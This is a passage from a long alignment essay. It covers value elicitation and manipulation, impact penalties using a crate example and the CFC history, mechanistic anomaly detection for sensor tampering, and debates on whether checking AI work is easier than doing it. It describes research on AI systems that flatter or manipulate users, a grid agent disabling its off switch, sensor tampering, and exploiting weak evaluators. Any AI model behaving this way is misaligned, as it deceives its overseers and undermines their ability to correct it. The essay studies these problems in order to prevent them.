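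In the main example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible carefully picks a ten-second advertisement. A woman watches it, and five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. On every day in between, she eats, nobody hurts her, and her reasoning about her life seems normal. H_limit is now a paperclip enthusiast, so the AI has no reason to warn the woman about the advertisement.

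The proposed remedy relies on such manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it. Suppose the marketer could show the woman any of 1,000 advertisements, and she has no preference among them beforehand. She would later rate a world full of paperclips at 0 out of 10 after seeing any of 999 of them, and at 10 after seeing the remaining one. If the marketer runs that one and the AI consults only the woman who saw it, the score is 10. If the AI averages over all 1,000 versions of her, the score is 0.01. She doesn't have to know how the advertisement works, or even that anybody has manipulated her.

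The same arithmetic gives the wrong answer when good judgement is rare. Suppose people who breathe slightly different air seem fine at first but lose their reason so gradually that an observer can't tell anything is wrong. If most possible mixtures of gases have this effect, most versions of the woman end up deranged, and averaging gives their opinions more weight than those of the one who breathed ordinary air.

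Averaging could also filter out good arguments along with bad ones. When Wei Dai raised this problem, Christiano agreed that it would filter out any influence that significantly changes a person's values, unless she specifically wants that influence. If she can't tell whether a friend is helping or manipulating her, averaging won't help her find out. She could reflect on her own until she is wise enough to judge, talk only to people she trusts, or commit early to doing without powerful AI advisers.

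| What differs between versions of her | Most versions | The rare version | Whose view averaging favours | Whose view she would want to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which advertisement she sees | Keep their values | Comes to love paperclips | Most versions | Most versions |
| What air she breathes | Slowly lose their reason | Stays sane | Most versions | The rare version |
| Whether a friend finds a good argument | Keep a mistaken view | Corrects it | Most versions | The rare version |

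Christiano and colleagues suggest an exception for the air. The AI would normally go by the average, but it could favour an unusual situation if that situation most resembles the conditions to which people have adapted. They avoid favouring whatever would have happened by default, since the default may include a skilled manipulator. This rule works well for the air, but it is less clear what it implies about schools, printed books or conversations with an AI. All of these are remote from the conditions in which people evolved, and some have improved people's judgement.

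Averaging also requires the AI to know what else could have happened. If two marketers both promote paperclips, changing one's advertisement makes little difference because the other's will still succeed, so the AI would have to vary both decisions at once. It may be able to work out what each marketer could have done, or it may know only generally that somebody is trying to influence the woman. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that such questions will remain unsolved even if narrow elicitation works.

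The AI itself might also manipulate people, since it may be easier to make later people satisfied than to serve them well. The remedy is to separate the judges from the people they judge. For example, a woman in one future, whom nobody has flattered, would assess another future in which the AI flattered her into contentment. The AI would then gain nothing by making her easier to please in that second future. But the two versions of her may want different things, so the judge could reject a life that the other has good reasons to enjoy.

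These parts of the proposal have hardly advanced. The *Mike's-Eye View* still favours an AI that keeps its user safe, helps her learn about the world and leaves hard questions to her future self. But it says the most neglected part of ARC's programme is choosing what to align an AI to. It also says that how to reward the AI for making the world better, rather than for making the user think the world is better, is an unsolved technical problem.

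### The hospital, the waterworks and the canal

Narrow elicitation works best for missed instances. The hospital manager can ask, "Has anybody waited more than four hours since first arriving?" She still needs an honest reporter, and Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee one, even for questions as simple as hers.

When the cause of a harm is unfamiliar, whether a familiar question is enough depends on whether people can understand the harm itself. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, explained in the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's announcement that the method should still work if a thief uses technology beyond human understanding, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone. The waterworks engineer's question of whether anyone will fall ill meets that condition, because people understand illness.

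But suppose the old pipes release something that leaves everyone healthy and makes them slightly more obedient each winter, until hardly anyone is left who would object. As with the altered air, the engineer has to rely on averaging and its exceptions. He could ask directly whether the water will change people's characters, but character also changes with age, work and marriage, and he has no clear standard for which changes to forbid.

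A chain of delegates can protect an unfamiliar value better than waiting would, because H_limit judges today's actions. If the AI can predict that the townspeople's descendants will mourn the mussels, it can reject the canal before anyone starts to dig, based on a concept that no one in the town has yet.

This requires the kind of detailed prediction that Christiano and colleagues don't expect. Their AI would rely on present-day morality and a general aim of gaining influence to use later. The town's present-day morality gives the mussels no weight, and a canal brings in money, which is a very flexible kind of influence. An AI could therefore follow the proposal faithfully and still dig the canal.

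Averaging could even work against the mussels. The descendants care about extinction because something changed their values, perhaps a book or a persuasive teacher. If only a few of the town's possible futures contain that influence, the AI may discount the descendants' grief just as it discounts a passion for paperclips.

The AI could instead interpret "keeping options open" more broadly and preserve things that nobody values yet. That would protect the mussels, but it would also protect every rock and puddle along the route, so the town could never build its canal. To build anything, the AI needs some way to decide which irreversible changes are small enough to allow, and it would not get one from the townspeople's questions or from its predictions about their descendants.

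## Can side effects be caught without naming them?

There is a real case like that of the imaginary town with the canal, in which manufacturers spent decades selling a product that passed its tests and caused a harm nobody had tested for. Early household refrigerators ran on gases such as sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when it leaked. In the late 1920s the engineer Thomas Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne, working for General Motors, looked for a safer gas. According to the magazine Invention & Technology, they tested each candidate for boiling point, flammability, toxicity and other physical properties. Dichlorodifluoromethane, later sold as Freon, did well on the first three. In 1930 Midgley inhaled it in front of the American Chemical Society and blew out a candle, to show that it neither poisoned him nor burned.

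Manufacturers used Freon and other chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. By 1968 they had sold 2.3 billion CFC spray cans in the United States, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock detected the gases in the air over England. According to a Macmillan textbook, the news caused no alarm because people considered CFCs safe, but it led the chemist Sherwood Rowland to wonder what eventually happened to them.

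Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina proposed an answer in 1974. CFCs are so stable that they can drift up to the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can break up many ozone molecules because it emerges from each cycle of reactions unchanged. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, and it causes skin cancer. The chairman of DuPont, which made CFCs, reportedly called the theory "a science fiction tale", according to History of Information. Scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, 55 years after Midgley's candle demonstration.

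Midgley would have understood the criterion "this gas gives nobody cancer", but he didn't know the chemistry that connected a spray can to a tumour. His experience with older refrigerants gave him reason to ask about fire and poison, not the upper atmosphere. The stability that made CFCs attractive also allowed them to reach the ozone layer.

Lovelock found a lasting change in the air three years before anyone could explain why it mattered. This suggests that an overseer could deal with harms she can't foresee by making a machine avoid, or at least report, large changes of any kind.

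### A penalty for closing off possibilities

Researchers developed two influential versions of this idea in 2018 and 2019, for simple learning agents that moved around small grids. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the difference between a vase and an omelette. A robot that crosses a room shouldn't break a vase on the way, but a robot that makes an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on everything irreversible would rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the robot's reward instead:

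reward − β · d(s; s′)

Here s is the state of the world and s′ is a baseline to compare it with, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. The deviation d measures how far apart the two are, and β determines how heavily the deviation is penalized.

A simple choice for d is unreachability, the difficulty of getting back from s to s′. But any irreversible act makes this as large as it can be, so a robot that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability:

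d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can certainly get from state s to state x, and 0 if it never can. The measure is therefore the average loss of reachability over all states. In another version, states that take longer to reach count for less.

For example, a robot might be in a three-by-three room with a crate on the middle square, covering a drain. The robot can push the crate but can't pull it. From the middle, it can get the crate to any of the nine squares. Once the crate is against a wall, the robot can't get behind it and can only slide it along the wall, which leaves three possible squares, and once the crate is in a corner, the robot can't move it at all.

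Suppose the robot earns 10 points for uncovering the drain, or 11 if the crate ends up in a corner, where it takes up less room. To simplify the arithmetic, the table uses only the crate's position as the state and applies the penalty once, at the end, with β = 10.

| Where the crate ends up | Squares it can still reach | Reward | Reward after unreachability penalty | Reward after relative reachability penalty |
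|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (the robot does nothing) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 3 | 10 | 10 − 10 × 1 = 0 | 10 − 10 × 6/9 ≈ 3.3 |
| In a corner | 1 | 11 | 11 − 10 × 1 = 1 | 11 − 10 × 8/9 ≈ 2.1 |

With the unreachability penalty, the robot wedges the crate into a corner for one point. With relative reachability, it leaves the crate against a wall, where somebody can still move it a little, even though nobody told the robot that corners were a problem.

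However, the result depends on β. Below 4.5 the robot prefers the corner, and above 15 it leaves the drain covered. Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for each penalty in each grid, choosing the value that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. An overseer worried about harms she can't name has no such measure to tune β with.

### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can make a robot behave strangely. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot takes the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. In another grid, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would be destroyed if it stayed on the belt. If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, some versions of the penalty make it rescue the vase, collect the reward and put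 the vase back on the belt.

*Low impact*, an Arbital article, has a grimmer example. If people ask an AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, it might cause other deaths to offset the lives it saves, so that the world's death rate stays the same.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems in their grids by comparing each action with doing nothing for just that one step. The agent then gets a penalty for each change only once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. But doing nothing can itself cause harm. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing for a moment, it crashes, which would spill any coffee it is carrying, so the car gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while it drives.

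Comparing an AI's actions with inaction can also hide an effect that several AIs share. Stuart Armstrong noticed that if two AIs were each ready to take over the other's task, each could calculate that its own work made almost no difference, although together they changed a great deal. Spray can makers could have reasoned the same way. If rivals would have filled any gap in the market, each firm's effect on the air was close to zero, even though the industry sold billions of cans.

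### Why random goals can work

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure an action by how much it changes the machine's ability to pursue other goals. They give the machine a set of auxiliary goals, which it never has to achieve, and define

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the machine could expect to earn under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The machine's reward becomes

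R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the penalty is a fraction of what the machine could have achieved anyway. The number λ plays the same role as β. Relative reachability is roughly the special case in which there is one auxiliary goal for reaching each state.

The auxiliary goals can even be random. In the room with the crate, suppose each goal gives every square a random score between 0 and 1. If we ignore the time it takes to move the crate, the robot's best possible score on a goal is the highest score among the squares the crate can still reach. The highest of n such random numbers averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.9 for nine squares, 0.75 for three and 0.5 for one. Pushing the crate against a wall therefore lowers the robot's average best score by 0.15, or about 17%, and pushing it into a corner lowers it by 0.4, or about 44%.

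A few goals are enough to distinguish the corner from the wall. With the crate against a wall, the robot could still do everything it can do with the crate in the adjoining corner. The penalty for the corner is therefore at least as large as the penalty for the wall under every goal, whatever its random scores.

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five grids, usually with 30 random goals, but found that five could be enough. They point out that if the values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would expect to need an enormous number of random goals to get one that resembled "don't have side effects". The best version of their agent avoided the side effect in all five grids, while relative reachability with the inaction baseline avoided it in three.

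One of the grids contained an off switch that would end the run unless the agent disabled it. An agent can't achieve any goal once it is switched off, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone doesn't prevent this. Turner and colleagues also penalised gains, which made their agent leave the switch alone. But as Krakovna and colleagues note, penalising gains can also stop an agent from making changes that people want.

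These experiments showed that a penalty could work in worlds small enough to list every state. Krakovna and colleagues' exact method compares all pairs of states and needs a simulator to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing, so it isn't practical for anything much more complicated. Turner and colleagues expected theirs to scale better because it needs values for only a few goals. Turner built on the method and restated the result about random goals in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

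On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Victoria Krakovna described work on side effects as a minimal form of value alignment, since a general rule such as "low impact" may be easier to capture than everything people want. The idea has since become less prominent. Christiano didn't mention impact penalties in *Returning to ARC* (2026), where he put most current alignment research into three groups: shaping how models generalise, preventing malicious behaviour and detecting misalignment.

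### A change in whose terms?

The room with the crate has nine squares because we chose to describe it that way. In the real world, somebody has to decide what counts as a state or a feature before anyone can measure a change. *Low impact* argues that the choice of which variables matter depends on the full complexity of human values, but an impact measure was supposed to work without those values.

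If people choose the features, the measure misses whatever they overlook. If Midgley had drawn up a list in 1930, it would have covered fires, poisonings and perhaps bad smells, but not chlorine in the stratosphere. Filling a billion spray cans would therefore have left every feature unchanged and incurred no penalty. A list written by the townspeople would likewise miss the mussels' extinction.

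Using the AI's own features solves this problem but creates another. Suppose the robot's model divides the top right-hand corner of the room into 91 slightly different resting places for the crate and treats the other eight squares as before, giving 99 states in total. A crate against the right-hand wall can still reach 93 of them, so the relative reachability penalty is only 6/99, or about 0.06. A crate against the left-hand wall can reach just three, so the penalty is 96/99, or about 0.97. Nobody in the room cares exactly how the crate sits in the corner, yet the robot now has a strong reason to push it right rather than left.

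Random goals don't avoid this difficulty if each of the 99 states gets its own score, because the list of states they score is not random. The average goal is worth 0.99 if the robot does nothing, about 0.989 with the crate against the right-hand wall and 0.75 with it against the left.

A measure can also break down when the AI improves its model of the world. *Low impact* gives the example of a penalty on the movement of atoms, which falls to zero for every action once the AI describes the world without atoms. A penalty on the number of things an action affects can fail in the opposite way. At first, an AI with a crude model may believe that most of its actions affect only a few things. Once it understands physics well enough to see that every action slightly affects everything within its reach, all its actions get the same maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences what it does.

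The weather creates a similar loophole because almost any action eventually rearranges the air in the atmosphere. A count of displaced molecules may be only slightly higher when the AI deliberately causes a hurricane than when it does something harmless. The AI could ignore effects that nobody can foresee, but then it might release a poison as long as it didn't know who would breathe it.

### Can better goals or weights fix the measure?

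One reply is that impact concerns changes in what people can do, not what the world is made of. A woman who learns about quarks can still cook dinner and catch her train. If the auxiliary goals are everyday ones, such as keeping people healthy or growing lettuce, the penalty should stay much the same whatever features the AI uses, as long as it can predict how its actions affect those goals.

Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could train a robot to handle vases, clean floors and make widgets, and then use what it learned as auxiliary goals when they give it a more ambitious task. The robot would become cautious about anything that affected vases, floors or the widget machinery, without a separate rule for each possible accident.

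This could have worked for CFCs. An AI that understood ozone chemistry would have predicted that spray cans would make it harder to keep outdoor workers healthy, and would have counted that against the cans. Nobody would have had to mention ultraviolet light or cancer. The same goal would also cover any other threat to the workers' health in the AI's model. But the AI would still have to connect the word "healthy" to its own concepts, which is the problem of ontology identification, and it couldn't penalise harm from chemistry it didn't know.

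An impact measure based on everyday goals would not protect the mussels. One based on random goals over the AI's own features might, since any goal that depends on living mussels becomes impossible once they are extinct. Impact measures are unusual among the remedies because they can give weight to something nobody values yet, but the weight may be too small to matter. Suppose the canal's direct route destroys 10,000 distinctive rocks as well as the mussels, while a detour destroys 10,000 other rocks and spares the mussels. If every loss carries the same penalty, the direct route incurs 10,001 penalties and the detour 10,000. For the AI to build either canal, 10,000 penalties must total less than the canal is worth, so each must be less than a ten-thousandth of its value. The AI will therefore choose the detour only if the extra expense is below that fraction of the canal's value.

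Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. This would solve the problem of the rocks and of the crate's exact position in its corner. But the townspeople would also give the mussels a weight of zero, so the method would lose its advantage over their judgement.

In a discussion of *Low impact*, one participant argued that people wouldn't have to list everything they wanted to forbid, only give the AI enough information to predict which changes they would object to. Another replied that he wasn't assuming an explicit list either, but feared that trying to teach the AI the whole category of things to avoid would fail. He would worry much less if he knew of a simple concept that covered everything an AI shouldn't do, still let it do something useful, and held up under strong optimisation.

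*Low impact* describes a more modest use for an impact measure: showing operators a plan's largest effects and letting them decide. The operators could approve the expected ones, such as people cured of cancer noticing that they feel better, and investigate the rest. The measure would then need to identify every large effect, but wouldn't have to separate good effects from bad.

The history of CFCs gives this proposal mixed support. Lovelock's finding was a report of this kind, and it led to the discovery of the harm, but only because Rowland asked what would happen to the gas next. Most people saw a harmless substance in a new place. The townspeople, who don't mind losing the mussels, would have even less reason to investigate.

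So far, existing concepts have been enough to describe the bad behaviour of AI agents. In 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported out-of-scope actions that could be described in ordinary words, such as breaking into another organisation's computers. Christiano, in *Returning to ARC*, doesn't expect anything "conceptually surprising" to separate a model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face for reward from one that would try to take over the US government.

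### Good results for unusual reasons

Christiano's mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a good-looking result came about for the usual reason, regardless of the size of the change. A program would compare the reasons in the model's own terms, so nobody would have to name either the usual reason or the unusual one.

The earlier cases, from which researchers learn the usual explanation, may include a few bad ones. ARC suggests that researchers choose a small number ε that they believe is larger than the share of bad cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the earlier cases might be the complete set of good reasons, so a new case passes only if every such set can explain it.

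Suppose there are four reasons why the SmartVault's diamond appeared safe in earlier cases, and the researchers set ε at 0.5%.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of earlier cases | New case of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90.0% | Passes |
| The lock stops a thief | 9.7% | Passes |
| A dog scares a thief away | 0.2% | Raises an alarm |
| A thief tampers with the camera | 0.1% | Raises an alarm |
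| A new kind of defence stops a thief | 0% | Raises an alarm |

If we leave out the lock, the other reasons account for only 90.3% of the cases, which is too few, so the lock must be a good reason. If we leave out tampering, the rest account for 99.9%, so tampering might be bad and the program raises an alarm. It raises an alarm about the dog for the same reason. Lowering ε to 0.15% would clear the dog and still catch the tampering, but the researchers would have to know that tampering was that rare.

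The new kind of defence raises an alarm at any setting, which ARC regards as a more serious problem. One proposed solution adds a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence succeeds, the diamond's safety explains both the camera's picture and the plate's reading, as it did in the earlier cases. A thief who tampers with both sensors produces the same readings whether or not the diamond is safe. A program that looked for the shared cause of the two readings might therefore accept a new defence and reject new tampering.

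This method also depends partly on how the model represents the world. ARC considers a model in which a billion equally important regularities explain why a diamond stays where it is. If ε is one in a billion, the program can leave out any one of them, so it can't distinguish a case that depends on a single harmless regularity from a case of tampering. How finely the model divides the explanation into regularities affects which cases raise an alarm, much as the number of resting places in the corner affected the penalty for moving the crate.

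Mechanistic anomaly detection can expose a faked good result, even if no person understands how it was faked, but it can miss a terrible side effect of a genuine one. Even a perfect detector would probably have missed the harm from CFCs. Hairspray worked for the usual reasons, and the people who used it stayed healthy that week for the usual reasons, while the damage occurred in the ozone layer. Likewise, boats would pass along the town's canal because it was full of water, whether or not any mussels were left.

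Researchers can test the idea on problems much simpler than a vault. ARC proposes one based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid. In the training cases, one glider passes a first sensor and reaches a second 200 steps later. The detector would then have to recognise a case in which two different gliders happened to hit the sensors 200 steps apart, producing the same readings for a different reason.

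Tests on language models have had mixed results. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI trained models to answer as accurately as they could when a question began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". Bob's answers were sometimes right, so a correct answer didn't reveal which method the model had used. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested a large variety of detectors on models like these in 2025 and found none that worked across all models and tasks. It concluded that such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but probably need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher.

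In a 2026 account of ARC's plans, one of its researchers lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. For now, ARC has mostly moved to the more basic problem of predicting a network's behaviour from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for a simple type of network, but only before training, when its weights are still random. A trained network has structure that such an estimate would have to account for, and ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to do that in even one non-trivial case.

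Christiano still believes that explanations would help developers train models to produce good results for the right reasons. But he writes that ARC has done little on this recently, because finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck. He thinks explaining a network's behaviour is probably much harder than training the network to produce it. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

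## What does this mean for the claim that checking is easier than doing?

Translators, honest reporters and impact measures would all give an overseer information she lacks. Many researchers think she can manage with less, because checking work is usually easier than doing it. Someone who could never build a telephone can still choose between two. If this is also true of the work of very capable AI systems, an overseer can give them jobs she couldn't do herself and reject whatever they do badly.

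A person checking an AI's work judges it by criteria stated in her own words. If a plan is bad in a way she has no words for, or wouldn't think to look for, it may pass every check she makes.

### Critics that point out flaws

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, defended the claim in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He expected ordinary human feedback to fail eventually, because people's ability to judge results doesn't keep up as AI systems take on harder tasks. He proposed using other AI systems to help people judge. For example, a person is unlikely to find every bug in a large program written by a model, but a second model can identify a line that fails on a particular input, and the person can then test that input.

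Leike proposes repeating this step. Developers first train an assistant on tasks that people can judge unaided, then use it to help judge harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. He acknowledges that it is hard to know when to trust the assistant. A system might detect that a task is too hard for its trainers to judge, and exploit this.

Leike suggests planting flaws to measure whether an assistant helps evaluators. Researchers take a model's answer to a real question and make a second version with a subtle mistake. Each evaluator sees only one version, with or without the assistant's help, and looks for a mistake. In a related experiment with summaries, people found more flaws when they could read a model's critiques. Tests with planted flaws are useful, but they cover only flaws that somebody can plant and the researchers can recognise.

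He also argues that good research ideas are easier to evaluate than to produce, because researchers evidently can convince each other of them. Otherwise, everybody would have to wait until they thought of each idea independently.

Paul Christiano went further in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wrote that, in his experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also doubted that AI systems would soon have very alien concepts, because they might learn much of how to think by predicting people and might acquire most of their scientific knowledge through recognisable hypotheses and experiments. He argued that since they are fast and cheap, they could transform the world well before they understood much of it better than people do.

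Christiano doesn't think people can check everything. In the same article, he repeats the warning from his SmartVault work that an AI could tamper with sensors in ways nobody would recognise.

### What buyers don't notice

John Wentworth thinks most of his disagreements with Christiano come down to this claim. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he thoroughly researched an object in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would usually find faults he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a fault that doesn't affect what people buy. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner. The buyer feels cold air from the front, but the machine also blows indoor air out through the hose, so warm air leaks into the house to replace it.

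Wentworth's other example is a sore neck. Someone sits at a desk whose screen is at an awkward height and, without noticing, tilts his head to see it. Hours later his neck hurts, and he has to think to work out why. Before buying the chair and desk, he could easily have checked that the chair would hold him and that the desk didn't wobble. Wentworth argues that the properties people can easily verify usually don't include all the ones that matter to them.

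The buyer knows what a sore neck is and would understand the explanation at once, so this is a missed instance and involves no unfamiliar concept. That makes the example more worrying in one respect, because ordinary people designed the furniture and millions of others have already tried it.

Critics replied that the most important property of a chair, that one can sit on it, is easy to verify, and that people live far better by buying things than by making everything themselves. One added that when he looks into a popular product, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't appreciated. Wentworth's examples are compatible with these points, since a chair that gives its owner a sore neck is still better than no chair. An overseer can tolerate many unnoticed faults if they are all this minor.

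Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that an AI more capable than people in some field will consider options that people never would, and that its plan has to work in a world that people only partly understand. If people could foresee all the plan's effects, he argues, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that people couldn't check any plan powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI.

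He compares the overseer to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner. She could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because she doesn't know the laws of physics it relies on. But she could put her hand in front of the machine and feel that the air is cold. Her criterion, "the room gets cooler", would be a good one for an air conditioner, but she couldn't use it to find out what the refrigerant did to the ozone layer.

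Yudkowsky also claims that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts at all, and he thought this very likely of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Anthropic's study of Claude, in which many steps of reasoning corresponded to ordinary words, doesn't support a claim that strong about language models. But his argument about uncheckable plans doesn't depend on it, because an AI that thought entirely in human concepts could still know a fact about chemistry that its overseers didn't.

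### A program that stops

Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the general principle that checking is easier than doing. He thinks many people get this principle from problems such as solving equations, where finding a solution may take hours and checking one takes seconds. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Checking is easy within that class by definition, so it is not surprising that checking is easier than solving there.

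His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, for example by telling a computer to print "hello" and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

An overseer only has to check the program in front of her, though, not every possible program. If it contains no loops, she can easily see that it will stop. If she can't tell, she can ask for a simpler program or for a proof. A similar request helps with numbers. Multiplying two primes with hundreds of digits is easy, but working out from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is practically impossible. Once the author supplies the factors, anyone with a computer can check them.

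Sending work back helps only if the overseer realises that she doesn't understand it. The dangerous answers are the ones she confidently misreads, and an AI that learns from her approval may learn to produce them. Checking that a plan is safe is also harder than it sounds, because she has to rule out every terrible effect. One commenter on Wentworth's article compares this to making sure that a document contains no hidden message. An honest author can't prove this by pointing to something in the document, as someone who had found a message could.

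For this reason the optimists rely on critics. Confirming that a program has a particular security hole is much easier than confirming that it has none. In the comments on Wentworth's article, one participant had looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave. Laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. The participant hadn't found an example where recognising it would take a lot of time or expertise, and wanted to see one.

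Another participant replied that people wouldn't expect to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. That objection is fair in many fields, but in programming, a critic can prove that a security hole exists by breaking in, even if the overseer can't follow the critic's explanation.

### Experiment, proof or argument

Few plans are as easy to test as a program. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. Ordinary science is less clear-cut, but scientists can test claims by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. Experiments and formal methods don't help much in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which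 includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate. People judge these claims by thinking and arguing about them, and no later result shows who was right.

He considers the human record fairly strong in ordinary science but rather weak in conceptual research, because disagreements there are widespread and seldom end. Many fields lie between the two. Economists, for instance, often can't run controlled experiments and have to rely on existing data.

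An overseer can also judge the process behind a piece of work. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory may trust it because she knows that several professors wrote it and were trying to get it right. This kind of evidence is harder to get for an AI system. Carlsmith therefore suggests that developers first automate research that experiments can test, and use it to find better ways of judging everything else. He assumes here that the systems aren't secretly working against their overseers, and expects the task to be harder if they are.

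In the comments on his essay, one reader objected that ordinary science also depends on new concepts. The reader had looked up how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, and found two experiments with estimates of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would have produced the same two numbers. He believed that the first experiment actually measured how long the chemical took to drift out of the gap between the cells. To discover this, a scientist has to think of asking whether the experiment measures what it is supposed to, without any cue from her instruments.

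Carlsmith agreed that scientists need such ideas, but he divides research by how people can evaluate an idea once it's proposed. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because it led to predictions that astronomers could test. The same is true of the idea about brain cells if somebody can design an experiment to test it.

The reader still objected that he can usually verify an AI's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but when it tells him the paper is fine, he can't verify that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that developers face the same problem whenever they ask an AI for good ideas, including ideas for building more capable AI, so they will have strong commercial reasons to solve it. The reader roughly agreed, but pointed out that the solution might require systems quite unlike today's.

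New concepts can therefore be testable, but only if they make a difference to the result of an experiment or to what can be proved. People who had never thought about the ozone layer could test the claim that chlorine destroys ozone. The townspeople could likewise test the claim that their canal will wipe out the mussels, but they couldn't learn from an experiment whether to care.

### A theorem with a machine-checked proof

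A formal proof gives an overseer the best protection against concepts she doesn't share. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that a conclusion follows from its premises.

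A proof in Lean can be any length and can use ideas no mathematician has had, provided that it defines them in terms Lean already accepts. The person relying on the proof needs to understand only the statement of the theorem, which a mathematician can usually read even if she can't follow the proof. The criterion "this statement is true" therefore works no matter how alien the reasoning is.

This applies only to results that somebody has put into Lean. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

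The Lean statement must also mean what people think it means. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean version says "numbers" instead of "primes". The computer will correctly accept a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers. In a less serious case, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the Lean version does solve the problem.

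Lean also cannot determine whether a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If so, people did not choose these problems, although they can still read the statements.

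Mathematicians also want to understand *why* a theorem is true. When people wrote all the proofs, at least one person normally understood each correct proof, so nobody needed a separate criterion for understanding. A machine can now produce a correct proof that nobody understands. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted insists that people still need to understand such results, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). Understanding is a familiar value that the old criterion, correctness, didn't need to mention.

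### A drug whose effects take years

A drug trial protects an overseer in a different way, because it can give evidence that a drug works even if no one understands why. Suppose an AI system designs a pill for arthritis, and no chemist can explain why it should work. Doctors give it to 3,000 patients chosen at random, give a dummy pill to 3,000 others, and record pain, heart attacks and deaths in both groups for two years. If the first group has less pain and no more heart attacks or deaths than the second, the pill probably works.

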